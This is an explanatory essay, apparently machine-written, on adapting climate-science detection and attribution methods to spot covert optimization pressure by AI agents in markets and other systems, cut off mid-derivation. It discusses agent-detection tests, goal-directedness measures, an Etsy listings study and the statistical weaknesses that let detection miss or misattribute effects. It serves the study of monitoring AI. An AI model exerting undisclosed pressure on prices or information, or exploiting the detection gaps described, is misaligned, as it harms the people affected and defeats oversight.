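# Detecting and Attributing Covert AI Optimization Pressure in Markets, Information Flows and Infrastructure

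## What counts as optimization pressure, and what it means to detect and attribute it

Climate scientists use "detection" to mean showing that a quantity has changed by more than it ordinarily varies, and "attribution" to mean estimating how much each possible cause contributed. The same tasks come up in markets, the circulation of news and physical infrastructure, where AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with little supervision) increasingly take part. An agent could push prices, attention or the load on a power grid steadily in one direction without anyone having told the public. Whether an outsider could discover this from data is an open problem. No published study appears to have applied the climate methods to it in full, so most conclusions rest on related cases and on argument.

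### A price index that drifts

In an invented case, a statistics office publishes an index of car-rental prices. The index has climbed slowly for twenty years, and its departures from trend over two-year periods have had a standard deviation of 3%. Then several hundred rental firms hand their pricing to AI agents, and two years later the index is 6% above trend. An analyst has only the index, with no cost data, no list of the firms that use agents, and no access to the software.

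Detection is easier than attribution. The *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010), a guide for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors, defines detection as showing that a system has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. A change counts as detected when ordinary variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example when the chance is below 10%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) used much the same wording. If the index's departures from trend follow a normal distribution, a rise of 6% or more turns up by chance in about 2.3% of two-year stretches, so the analyst has detected a change. The detection is slightly shaky because twenty years contain only ten separate two-year stretches, which are few from which to judge how much an index ordinarily varies. The analyst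 also has to measure from the trend, since rental prices would have gone on rising anyway.

Attribution, in the same guidance, means weighing the contributions of several causes and attaching a statistical confidence to the result. For the rental index, a finished attribution might be that pricing agents added 2 of the 6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5, and that higher vehicle prices added most of the rest. This requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of where the index would have stood had the firms kept their human pricing staff and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe that baseline. Climate scientists use simulations to build theirs, but an analyst with a single column of prices can't build one, because a fuel shock, a merger and a few hundred pricing agents can all produce the same 6% rise. Hegerl and colleagues call an influence a confounding factor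 when it affects the outcome and the study's design leaves it out, and a study of prices alone leaves out every influence.

In this respect, prices are more like the systems that climate affects than like the climate itself. According to IPCC text in ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, a page of an online encyclopedia on climate impacts, the main challenge with changes in the climate itself is to separate human influence from internal variability. With impacts on other systems, it is often to separate the influence of climate from that of other outside forces.

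A method's false-positive rate, power and coverage also indicate how far to trust it. Suppose the analyst gets better data and devises a procedure to detect whether AI agents raised a market's prices. A colleague runs a placebo test by trying it on 100 markets where no firm used agents. If the procedure reports an AI effect in 14 of them, its false-positive rate is 14%. The colleague then tries it on 100 markets where agents did raise prices. If it finds the effect in 60, its power is 60%. Coverage is how often the procedure's intervals contain the true value. Its 95% intervals for the agents' contribution should contain the true contribution in about 95 of every 100 markets. If they do so in only 70, the procedure is overconfident, even if its best guesses are decent.

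The 2.3% from the detection step covers only the risk that ordinary variability produced the rise, so it is not the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. A fuel shock can cause a real 6% rise in a market with no agents. A procedure that attributes every detected rise to agents would then get the cause wrong, even though it detected the rise correctly.

### Presence, effect, selection and intention

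Optimization pressure is a sustained push on an outcome by a system that selects its actions for their effect on that outcome and would act differently if the effect changed. It is covert when nobody has disclosed it to those affected or to the analyst, even if nobody meant to hide it. For example, a rental firm may never have thought to mention its pricing software.

In the rental market it would be easy to slide between four different claims.

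The weakest claim is that AI is present. In this case, the agents set the prices, but the staff would have set the same ones, and the index rose because vehicles became more expensive.

AI may also have an effect without optimizing for it. Suppose several firms run car parks, and each firm's pricing agent follows a fixed rule of charging 1% more than the most expensive rival nearby. Once enough firms use the rule, prices keep rising, which would not have happened without the agents. But the rule does not depend on that result, and the agents would keep applying it even if it emptied their own car parks.

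An agent that tries out prices, records the margin each one brings and moves toward those with better margins is selecting its actions for their effects. If customers became more sensitive to price, the agent would settle on different prices.

Intention comes last, and it may belong to a manager who bought the agents to raise prices or, on some accounts, to the system itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing AI agents, adopts a definition that Chiappetta and Mahari drew from American case law and philosophical texts, which combines purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Their proposed test examines, among other things, whether a system keeps its goal when the situation is ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. The examiner must be able to talk to the system, which is impossible for someone who has only a price index.

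Some of the four claims can be true when others are false. An agent can select for higher margins but have no effect on the index because rivals undercut it. A manager can intend to raise prices but buy software that doesn't raise them. Optimization pressure, as defined above, requires both the effect and the selection, but not the intention.

### The adaptation criterion

The last part of the definition, that the system would act differently if the effect changed, comes from work on how to recognise an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in another way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock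 that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side.

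Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. They put the variables of a causal model into two layers. One holds what happens in a single round: the mouse's choice, where it lands and whether it eats. The other holds the rule behind each of these: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on the cheese. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, gives the mouse a chance to learn of the change, and looks for a shift in its decision rule. To check the reason for a shift, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it lands, then changes the odds on the cheese again. If the decision rule does not change this time, the mouse's earlier adaptation was for the sake of the consequences. A similar test distinguishes ends from means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the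 ice, so position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese.

An investigator with access to a rental agent could run the same experiment on it. The investigator would change how strongly bookings respond to price and check whether the agent's pricing rule changes. Then a human would set the prices customers pay while the agent kept proposing its own, to see whether the agent stops adapting. A further test could show whether the agent pursues high prices or high margins. If the firm received a flat fee per rental whatever the customer was charged, an agent that pursues margins should no longer favor one price over another.

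Whether a system passes the test depends heavily on where its boundary is drawn. A thermostat by itself fails, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy once it is frozen. A market analyst may therefore see adaptation only when a vendor retrains its product, and a week-long test could miss it. Language-model agents are perhaps closer to the human case, since a user can tell them in plain words that conditions have changed.

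The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter has included. When the model omits what an agent actually pursues, the procedure labels its immediate causes as the goal. So an investigator with data on prices but not margins could do everything else correctly and still conclude that the agents pursue high prices.

### A matter of degree

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that such an attribution is justified to the extent that it helps with prediction.

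The calculation starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility function. For every level of success that a system could reach on that goal, one works out the most random behaviour that reaches exactly that level. This yields a family of predictions, from blind chance up to perfect pursuit, that assume as little as possible apart from the goal. One then picks the member that best predicts the observed behaviour and subtracts the score of a purely random guess. For a single decision with n options the formula is

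MEG = max over β of the average of [ log P_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ],

where P_β(action | situation) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). The number β says how reliably the system picks the better option.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and walks toward it 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting prediction also gives 80%, at β = log 2. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50/50 prediction scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A rental agent that picks the more profitable of two prices eight times in ten would also score 0.19 toward profit.

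A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tracks how accidental either success or failure looks. A system scores zero toward anything it can't influence, and low toward goals that are easy to achieve. In one simulation by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. When they lengthened the goal region from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence of optimization. By analogy, when costs are rising in the rental index example, almost any sensible pricing rule raises prices, so a price rise is poor evidence of what the rule was for.

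### What an observer can learn without experiments

Both proposals need experiments, which the analyst in the example can't run. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data and leave the purely observational case to future work. MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG can't be computed from observational data alone. Recorded decisions can supply the observed behaviour, but someone must still run other policies in the same environment to learn what those policies would have achieved. A low score also doesn't show that a system has no goal, since the investigator may have measured the wrong variable.

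Records of individual behaviour are also hard to interpret because, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a system may fail at a goal for lack of skill and so appear indifferent to it. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through grid mazes toward a marked square. As the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, its moves strayed further from the best route, even though its instructions stayed the same. They also put a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it, so an observer who saw only the paths might well have concluded that the model was trying to collect keys.

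Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One reason they give is that the same behaviour can fit both a broad goal and a more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a margin. Another is that working out each agent's goals quickly becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as they do in a market. By contrast, *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports near-perfect inference of agents' motivations from their actions in a navigation task, though under 50% accuracy for their belief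 systems. That is encouraging for anyone who can watch individual agents act, but the rental analyst sees only an average over several hundred firms.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection weakens the general notion of a goal more than it weakens the definition of optimization pressure, which depends only on whether behaviour would change if its effect on one named outcome changed. Sometimes outside events provide a test of this, as when a city caps rental prices at its airport or a tax changes how much a firm gains from an extra euro of price. If firms with agents then change their prices as a margin-seeker would, and firms with fixed rules do not, the analyst has some evidence of selection. To use that evidence, the analyst needs to know which firms use agents and which use fixed rules, and whether the agents could have learned about the change.

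### Three awkward cases

A human trader and an AI trader pursuing the same goal in the same market both exert optimization pressure. Kenton and colleagues count humans as clear cases of agents, because people usually adapt when they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed. So no test of adaptation, however good, can show that the adapting party is an AI. Attributing the pressure to an AI requires separate evidence, such as a record of who adopted what and when, or a pattern in the data that human traders do not produce.

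Some vendors openly advertise pricing software as a way to raise margins. If the software learns from results, it exerts optimization pressure on the margins of the firms that buy it. If it only executes preset rules, it fails the adaptation test on its own but passes when counted together with the staff who tune it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) similarly assigns the collective patterns of conventional trading algorithms to the firms that operate them. Whether the pressure is covert depends on who knows about it. Anyone can read the vendor's advertisement, but a customer at the rental desk does not know whether that firm bought the product.

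Each firm's software selects for that firm's margin and need not respond to the national index, which rises as a by-product. A claim of optimization pressure therefore has to name the outcome being selected for. The software may be optimizing for its users' margins, but saying that it pushes up the index describes only an effect.

The same reasoning applies when many copies of one model act alike without a shared aim. Each copy may exert pressure toward its own user's outcome, but their combined effect counts as optimization pressure only if something selects for it.

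### Sellers who write for machines

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) provides the most instructive hard case. It defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that influences AI agents without making the decision materially harder for people. The study used more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, to test whether listings written after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 had become more informative to machines.

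About 1.06 million of the listings dated from before the release and 5 million from after it. Frey and Ethayarajh had a language model, GPT-5-mini, mark listings "select" or "pass", as a stand-in for a shopping assistant. They then trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The amount of machine-usable information in a listing is how much the text improves the prediction, measured in bits. They balanced the two decisions, so a set of listings can average at most 1 bit per listing. The older listings averaged 0.645 bits, 0.355 below the maximum. The newer ones averaged 0.143 bits more, which closed about 40% of that gap.

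The timing is consistent with AI causing the change. The measure was flat before the release, jumped in the following half-year and then declined. It rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live listings, and was highest in the first half of 2025, the last period in the data. Controlling for price, reviews, ratings and similar attributes reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. Most variations in prompts and models gave estimates between 0.09 and 0.17 bits.

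In one placebo test, GPT-5-mini reworded older listings while keeping their facts, and the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so a machine-polished style does not explain the result. In the other, drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable change over the same period. A survey found no detectable gain for human readers, with newer listings holding 0.015 fewer bits of human-usable information (95% interval for the change: −0.044 to 0.014).

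These tests have gaps. Drug descriptions hardly change for any reason, so they can't rule out causes specific to Etsy, such as new advice from the platform to its sellers. The rewording test does not cover a seller who asks a chatbot which facts to add. The data are a snapshot from November 2025, so they include only the older listings that were still online three years later, and these may be unusual. Frey and Ethayarajh draw no causal conclusion and make no claim about sellers' intentions. *The Quiet Rewrite*, Chicago Booth's summary of the work, lists deliberate optimization, imitation of successful sellers and the habit of treating language models as a proxy for human buyers as possible motives.

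If the release of ChatGPT did cause the change, then AI was present and had an effect, and a correct attribution would name it as the cause. But no AI system in this account selects its actions in order to alter Etsy listings. The sellers do the adapting, and higher sales may have given them a reason to. Among newer listings that the agent would select, an extra bit of machine-usable information was associated with 81.9% more reviews, a rough proxy for sales, or 15.5% more after adjusting for differences between sellers and the age of the listing. The second rise, after ChatGPT began to read live pages, is roughly what the adaptation criterion would predict of people whose words had started to have a new effect. Even imitation may qualify if the system includes the process by which successful listings are copied, as Kenton and colleagues include the thermostat's designers.

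Frey and Ethayarajh's measure also has no direction, because it rises when an agent's decision to select or reject becomes easier to predict. The word "junk", for example, raises it. Their result therefore establishes a large and well-tested change in text, but not a push toward any particular choice. An analyst looking for covert AI pressure who used only the date of ChatGPT's release and the shift in the listings would have reported a false positive.

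Three questions need answers for the rental index and for any real market, news feed or power grid. How often do the available methods blame AI when it applied no pressure, or miss it when it did? What data do they need beyond the outcome itself? Which claims can their results support, ranging from the claim that something changed to the claim that somebody intended the change?

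## How climate science separates a driven change from natural variability

Climate scientists have to simulate their counterfactual baseline because there is only one Earth, and it has had heavy industry for two centuries. They can run a climate model, which is a physics program, with one suspected cause acting or with none. Optimal fingerprinting, the standard method for explaining long-term trends, compares the observed climate record with both kinds of run. Studies of a single heat wave or flood use other methods.

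*Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* (Cummins, Stephenson and Stott, 2022) traces the method to the climate physicist Klaus Hasselmann, who introduced it in 1979 and developed it in 1997. Allen and Tett (1999) treated it as a linear regression and proposed a test of its assumptions. Allen and Stott (2003) adapted it to account for uncertainty in the fingerprints, and physicists have since derived it from response theory, which describes how a system reacts to a small push. The method supports the IPCC's finding that human activity caused more than half of the warming of recent decades.

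### From simulations to a scaling factor

An analysis has five steps:

1. Run climate models many times with a single cause acting, such as greenhouse gases, and average the runs. The average pattern of change is that cause's fingerprint. Repeat for each cause.
2. Collect control runs, in which none of the causes changes. Whatever varies in them is the climate's own variability.
3. Regress the observations on the fingerprints, giving less weight to places and patterns that vary a lot in the control runs.
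4. Compute an interval for each scaling factor and apply the decision rule below.
5. Check whether the part of the observations that the fingerprints leave unexplained looks like the variability in the control runs.

The regression model is

Y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + … + noise.

Y is the list of observations, for example the average temperature of each region in each five-year period. Each X is a fingerprint, and each β is its scaling factor. A scaling factor of 0 means the fingerprint is absent from the observations, 1 means it is as strong as the models simulate, and 2 means it is twice that strong.

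The noise has a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each observation varies by itself and how far any two of them vary together. If two neighboring regions always warm and cool together, the second adds little information. The estimate takes account of this by weighting with the inverse of Σ:

β̂ = (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀΣ⁻¹Y.

The method is called "optimal" because no other unbiased linear estimate has a smaller variance if the analyst knows Σ and the fingerprints exactly.

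Analysts say they have detected a cause when the whole interval around its scaling factor lies above 0. If the interval also contains 1, the observed change is consistent with the simulated response, which Li and Li (2025), in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution*, count as enough to attribute the change to that cause.

### Three regions and one cause

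Suppose the models say that a cause warms three regions by 2, 1 and 1 degrees. The observed warming is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 degrees. In the control runs the first region has a noise variance of 4, the other two have a variance of 1, and the three vary independently. Weighting by the inverse covariance then just means dividing each region's contribution by its variance:

β̂ = (2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1.5/1 + 1 × 0.5/1) / (2²/4 + 1²/1 + 1²/1) = 3.5/3 = 1.17.

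The standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58, so the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 2.30. The interval lies just above zero, so the analyst has detected the cause, and the interval also contains the number 1.

The detection depends on the weighting. If all three regions counted equally, the noisy first region would dominate, and the estimate would be 1.33 with an interval from −0.05 to 2.72, which includes zero.

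The detection also depends on the control runs giving the correct noise variances. If the true variances are twice as large, the estimate is still 1.17, because the regions' relative weights have not changed. But the correct interval runs from −0.43 to 2.77, which includes zero, so the cause is no longer detected. An analyst who trusted the control runs would report intervals that are too narrow. Over many repetitions, these "95%" intervals would contain the true scaling factor about 83% of the time. Where the cause was absent, the analyst would report it in about 8% of cases, instead of the intended 2.5%.

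Requiring an interval to contain one is a weak test by itself. The interval from −0.43 to 2.77 also contains one, and so would almost any interval from a study with poor data. The interval from 0.04 to 2.30 is compatible with a cause that had a twentieth of the simulated effect, or more than double that effect.

Attribution is harder when there is a second possible cause. Suppose another cause warms the first two regions by 1 degree each and does not affect the third. With both fingerprints in the regression, the first cause's scaling factor falls to 0.67, with an interval from −1.12 to 2.46, and the second cause's is 1.00, with an interval from −1.77 to 3.77. The analyst can no longer detect either cause, because the two patterns overlap and three observations are too few to separate them. Real studies use hundreds of observations, spread over space and time, partly for this reason.

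### Fingerprints that are estimates

A fingerprint is an average over a limited number of runs, and each run has random variability. Ordinary regression treats the fingerprint as exact, which pulls the scaling factor toward zero. If the three-region fingerprint came from a single run as noisy as the observations, the denominator in the calculation above would average 6 instead of 3, and the estimate would be roughly half its true value.

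Allen and Stott's remedy was total least squares, which allows for noise on both sides of the equation. For one cause, it picks the β that minimizes

[sum of (observation − β × fingerprint)² / variance] / (1 + β²/n),

where n is the number of runs in the average. The numerator is the weighted misfit, which the earlier calculation minimized alone. The denominator says how much misfit to expect. The 1 stands for noise in the observations, and β²/n for noise in the fingerprint, which averaging reduces. With several causes, there is one such term for each.

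If the three-region fingerprint is an average of four runs, total least squares raises the estimate from 1.17 to 1.22. With 40 runs, the estimate still rounds to 1.17. The correction can matter more in real studies, where fingerprints are long lists of numbers and some signals are weak.

### The data behind a real analysis

Li and Li (2026), in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, illustrate the method with global mean temperature from 1966 to 2020. The observations are only 11 numbers, one for each five-year period. The fingerprints come from 43 simulation runs for greenhouse gases, 42 for aerosols (small airborne particles) and 40 for natural causes such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Another 181 control runs are used to measure the climate's own variability.

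These 181 are 70-year blocks cut from 29 control simulations, which lasted between about 100 and 1,200 years. Li and Li removed any slow drift from the simulations and chose the block length to match the 1951–2020 period of their main analysis. This assumes that the climate's variability has the same character in every block. The calculation also treats the blocks as independent, although 21 of them come from a single model, NorCPM1, according to the list of simulations in Li and Li's 2025 paper. If that model has the wrong variability, all 21 blocks may be wrong in the same way.

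Regional studies need much more data from the control runs. Li and Li divided the globe into 54 boxes and used 13 five-year means for each, which left 696 observations after gaps. A covariance matrix for N observations has N(N+1)/2 distinct entries, so theirs has 242,556. The 181 blocks together contain about 126,000 numbers, about half as many.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

When there are fewer control runs than observations, some combinations of regions will not vary at all in the runs. Suppose the three-region analyst has only two control runs, with departures from average of (2, 1, −1) and (−2, 0, 1). The first region plus twice the third is 2 − 2 = 0 in the first run and −2 + 2 = 0 in the second, so this combination appears to have no natural variability.

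Inverse weighting gives all the weight to such a quantity. The fingerprint's value for it is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the observed value is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the scaling factor would be exactly 1, with an interval of zero width. The true variance of this combination is 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, and the correct interval from it alone is −0.39 to 2.39. The two runs showed no variation in this combination only by chance, and the method used that zero variance both to set the weights and to calculate the interval.

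In practice, software can't invert such a matrix, and early studies avoided the problem by keeping only the few patterns that varied most in the control runs. But a milder form of the error remains even when the matrix is invertible. Li and Li's September 2026 paper gives large-sample formulas for it. If a study has 520 observations, 100 control runs and a dominant pattern of variability with 10 times the variance of the background noise, the formulas give an estimated strength for the pattern of about 15.7 instead of 10, and an estimated direction about 38 degrees from the true one. The estimate of the background noise is too low.

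The usual formula for an interval's width ignores all this. It is correct only when the weights are exactly the inverse of the true covariance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Fingerprinting in Detection and Attribution of Climate Change with Weight Matrix*, give the variance for any other weight matrix W (treating the fingerprints as exact):

(XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWΣWX (XᵀWX)⁻¹.

The formula still depends on the true Σ, which is unknown. The method was already decades old when statisticians first reported that this made its intervals too narrow.

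Simulation studies can measure how often the intervals contain the true scaling factor, because the researchers set its value. In 2025 Li and Li did this with 275 observations and 1,000 repetitions per setting. The older methods they compared already included a correction that widened the intervals through repeated simulation. But with 50 control runs, a number they describe as typical, those methods' nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 81–85% of the time in the harder of two noise settings. In the September 2026 study, which also used 1,000 repetitions, a nominal 90% interval contained it 80.6% of the time. That method estimated the main patterns of variability from 100 control runs and did not correct the bias in those estimates.

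| Study | Observations | Control runs | Nominal coverage | Older or uncorrected method | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, 2025 | 275 | 50 | 95% | 81–85% | 93% |
| Li and Li, 2025 | 275 | 400 | 95% | 94–97% | 95–96% |
| Li and Li, September 2026 | 520 | 100 | 90% | 80–81% | 89–90% |
| Li and Li, September 2026 | 520 | 400 | 90% | 88–90% | 89–92% |

The 2025 figures are for human causes in the harder noise setting. The 2026 figures are for simulations in which half of each fingerprint lay along the climate's main patterns of variability. When only a fifth did, the uncorrected method covered about 85% with 100 runs. In both studies the shortfall mostly disappears with 400 control runs, but few researchers have that many unless they pool runs from different models.

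A 90% interval that covers the true value only 81% of the time misses it almost twice as often as it should. Correcting the coverage makes intervals wider, which can change the result when the signal is weak. With 50 runs and a weak signal, the corrected intervals in the 2025 study were about 30% longer than those of one older method. Widening the three-region interval by 30% would give a range of −0.30 to 2.64, which includes zero.

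### Repairs

The most common fix is shrinkage, which adds a constant to every variance in the estimated matrix so that no combination of regions has an estimated variance of zero. In the example with two control runs, adding 1 to each region's variance raises the suspicious combination's estimated variance from 0 to 5, closer to the true value of 8.

Shrinkage makes the weights usable, but it does not ensure that the intervals have their stated coverage. To address this, the 2025 paper uses results on large random matrices to estimate the variance given by the formula above, including the part that depends on the unknown Σ. It then picks the constant that gives the smallest estimated variance. The September 2026 paper instead assumes that a few dominant patterns account for most of the climate's correlated variability, and corrects the bias in their estimated strengths.

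*Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, August 2026) replaces the added constant with a cubic curve, which can adjust large and small variances differently. In simulations with 624 observations and 200 to 800 control runs, the method's 90% intervals contained the true value 85–93% of the time. With 400 control runs and a true covariance that suited the curve, its intervals were about 40% shorter than those from ordinary shrinkage and had similar coverage. It had no clear advantage when the true covariance suited ordinary shrinkage.

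All these coverage figures come from artificial data in which the control runs have the same pattern of variability as the "real" climate, apart from an overall scale. They therefore measure the harm from having too few runs, but not from runs that have the wrong pattern.

### What the method finds for real temperatures

Li and Li (September 2026) compared three versions of the method on temperatures from 1951 to 2020, for the whole globe and seven smaller areas. All three versions detected human influence globally and in each smaller area, so the problem with narrow intervals does not put the main finding in doubt.

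Estimates of the size of each influence are less secure. For the Northern Hemisphere, the new method's interval for human influence lay entirely above one, which suggests that the models simulate too weak a response. A year earlier, Li and Li had applied a different method to much the same data and concluded that the models tend to overestimate the hemisphere's response. For natural causes in Eurasia, the 2026 intervals lay entirely below zero. Taken literally, this would mean that volcanoes and the sun had the opposite of their simulated effect. The paper puts this down to the difficulty of estimating a weak signal over a large and varied area.

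How the noise was estimated mattered most when the signal was weak. Li and Li also repeated the global analysis for periods that began in 1951 and ended with each IPCC assessment. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC thought an unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect unlikely. With modern data and models, the new method detects human influence in the period up to that report, but a standard shrinkage method does not. Both methods detect it in the periods up to the second assessment, a few years later, and all subsequent assessments.

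The models also vary more than the real climate in most regions. Analysts usually assume that modeled and real variability are equal, which here tends to make the intervals too wide. Using too few control runs has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel.

### Two rising lines

Series that drift over time can look related even when they are unrelated. Granger and Newbold showed in 1974 that regressing one random walk on another, independent one often gives a statistically significant result. A rental price index and the number of firms with pricing agents might both rise for years and pass an ordinary significance test only because both drift.

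Cummins and colleagues asked whether climate detection and attribution have this flaw. They argue that detection does not, because its test assumes no climate change, and without climate change the observations have no trend. Attribution is more exposed, because if the models' history of some cause contains an error that builds up year after year, the regression can assign part of one cause's effect to another.

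The safeguard is a property called cointegration. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them does not drift, like a dog and its owner who wander around a park but never get far apart. Cummins and colleagues proved, for an idealized linear climate, that observed and simulated temperatures are cointegrated under the usual assumptions: no important cause is left out, the effects of the causes add together, and each simulated cause has the right shape over time, though not necessarily the right size. The estimates then approach the true values even faster than in ordinary regression.

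They tested this on global mean surface temperature with simulations from 13 climate models and found no evidence against the assumptions. They conclude that attribution of changes in this one variable is very likely not spurious. They also used cointegration to calculate uncertainty without control runs, which removes the need to trust simulated variability.

### The dispute over the residual test

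Researchers who do rely on control runs can check them with the residual consistency test, which Allen and Tett proposed. It checks whether the residuals, the part of the observations that the fitted fingerprints leave unexplained, are about as large as the control runs predict. In the three-region example, the residuals are 0.67, 0.33 and −0.67. Squaring each one, dividing by its variance and adding up the results gives 0.67. If the control runs are right, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (three regions minus one cause). It should average 2 and exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the example passes.

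In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick published a critique of the method and the test, which Chen, Chen and Mu (2022) summarized in a statistical review written in response. Allen and Tett had justified their regression with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which a linear regression produces the most precise unbiased estimates. McKitrick argued that they misstated the theorem and left out a critical condition, that the noise must average zero whatever values the fingerprints take. He also argued that their method could not satisfy the theorem's conditions anyway, in part because it estimates a large covariance matrix from too few runs. Finally, he argued that the test was uninformative because they had never formally stated its null hypothesis, said which of the conditions it checks, or proved its distribution.

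Chen and colleagues agree with the criticism that Allen and Tett did not state the missing condition, but read it as implicit. They conclude that the method withstands much of the criticism if two conditions hold. The control runs must be independent of the observations, which is easy to defend because a simulation does not use the weather record that it will later help to explain. The runs must also give a consistent estimate of the real noise covariance, meaning one that approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. This is harder to defend, because more runs of a flawed model only give a better estimate of that model's variability.

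Chen and colleagues show that if the second condition fails, the scaling factors remain unbiased, though the method is no longer optimal. If the analyst keeps only some of the patterns of variability, the estimate is still the best among those that use the same patterns. The test's null hypothesis is that the control runs and the real climate have the same covariance. Under that hypothesis, Chen and colleagues derive the chi-squared distribution that Allen and Tett had used.

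This is a good defense of the estimate but a weaker one of the detection, because detecting a cause depends on the interval, and calculating the interval correctly requires the right covariance. In the three-region example with doubled variances, the scaling factor was still unbiased, but the detection was wrong.

So a lot depends on whether the test can catch bad control runs. Its power is poor in the three-region example. If the true variances are twice those in the control runs, the sum exceeds 5.99, and so reveals the error, in only about 22% of cases. Chen and colleagues say that the test's power needs further study, and suspect that another standard test, the likelihood ratio test, would do better.

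The test works better with more observations. In an August 2026 paper, Li and Li measured the error rates of a new version using several hundred observations. It wrongly rejected sound control runs in 5–8% of cases, close to the intended 5%. When the simulated variability grew over time and the real variability did not, it detected the mismatch in 93–100% of cases. But these rates apply when the analyst knows how much more variable the models are than the climate. When the analyst had to estimate this, false rejections rose to around 15%. Li and Li tried only one kind of flaw, so the test's power against others is still unknown.

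In the September 2026 analysis of real data, North America and its three subregions passed the new tests. The globe, the Northern Hemisphere, its middle latitudes and Eurasia all failed, with p-values close to zero. Li and Li suggest that a single adjustment doesn't fit large areas because variability differs too much from place to place within them.

Analysts also use the original test to decide how many patterns of variability to keep. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (2022) describes this as the most common way to make that choice, which can change the results considerably. The paper cites McKitrick's concerns and still describes the test as a well-motivated guide, but it proposes choosing the number of patterns as part of the estimation itself.

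Independent control runs don't guarantee the condition that McKitrick found missing, and the test can't establish it either. Suppose a second cause that nobody has thought of also warms the three regions in the proportions 2, 1 and 1. The regression adds the second cause's whole effect to the first cause's scaling factor and leaves the residuals unchanged, so the test result stays the same however good the control runs are. Climate scientists therefore have to rule out such a cause on physical grounds.

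## What could serve as the fingerprint of an AI system

Climate scientists get their fingerprints from physics-based models. Nobody has equations of that quality for a car-rental market or a news feed, so analysts need another way to find the fingerprint of a pricing agent. Response theory gives the best reason to think this is possible. *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems* (Lucarini and Chekroun, 2024) derives the fingerprinting regression from assumptions that many randomly fluctuating systems could meet, and names finance and quantitative social science as possible uses.

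### From a small push to a fingerprint

The derivation begins with a system that fluctuates around a steady long-run average, such as a climate with constant greenhouse gases. Several causes then push on it. Each push has a pattern that specifies where in the system it acts, a small strength ε, and a time profile g(t) that specifies how hard it acts at each moment.

Imagine running the pushed system many times and averaging the runs. The one real run will differ from that average because of ordinary variability. The average will in turn differ from the old long-run average because of the pushes. If the pushes are weak, this response is close to a sum with one term per cause:

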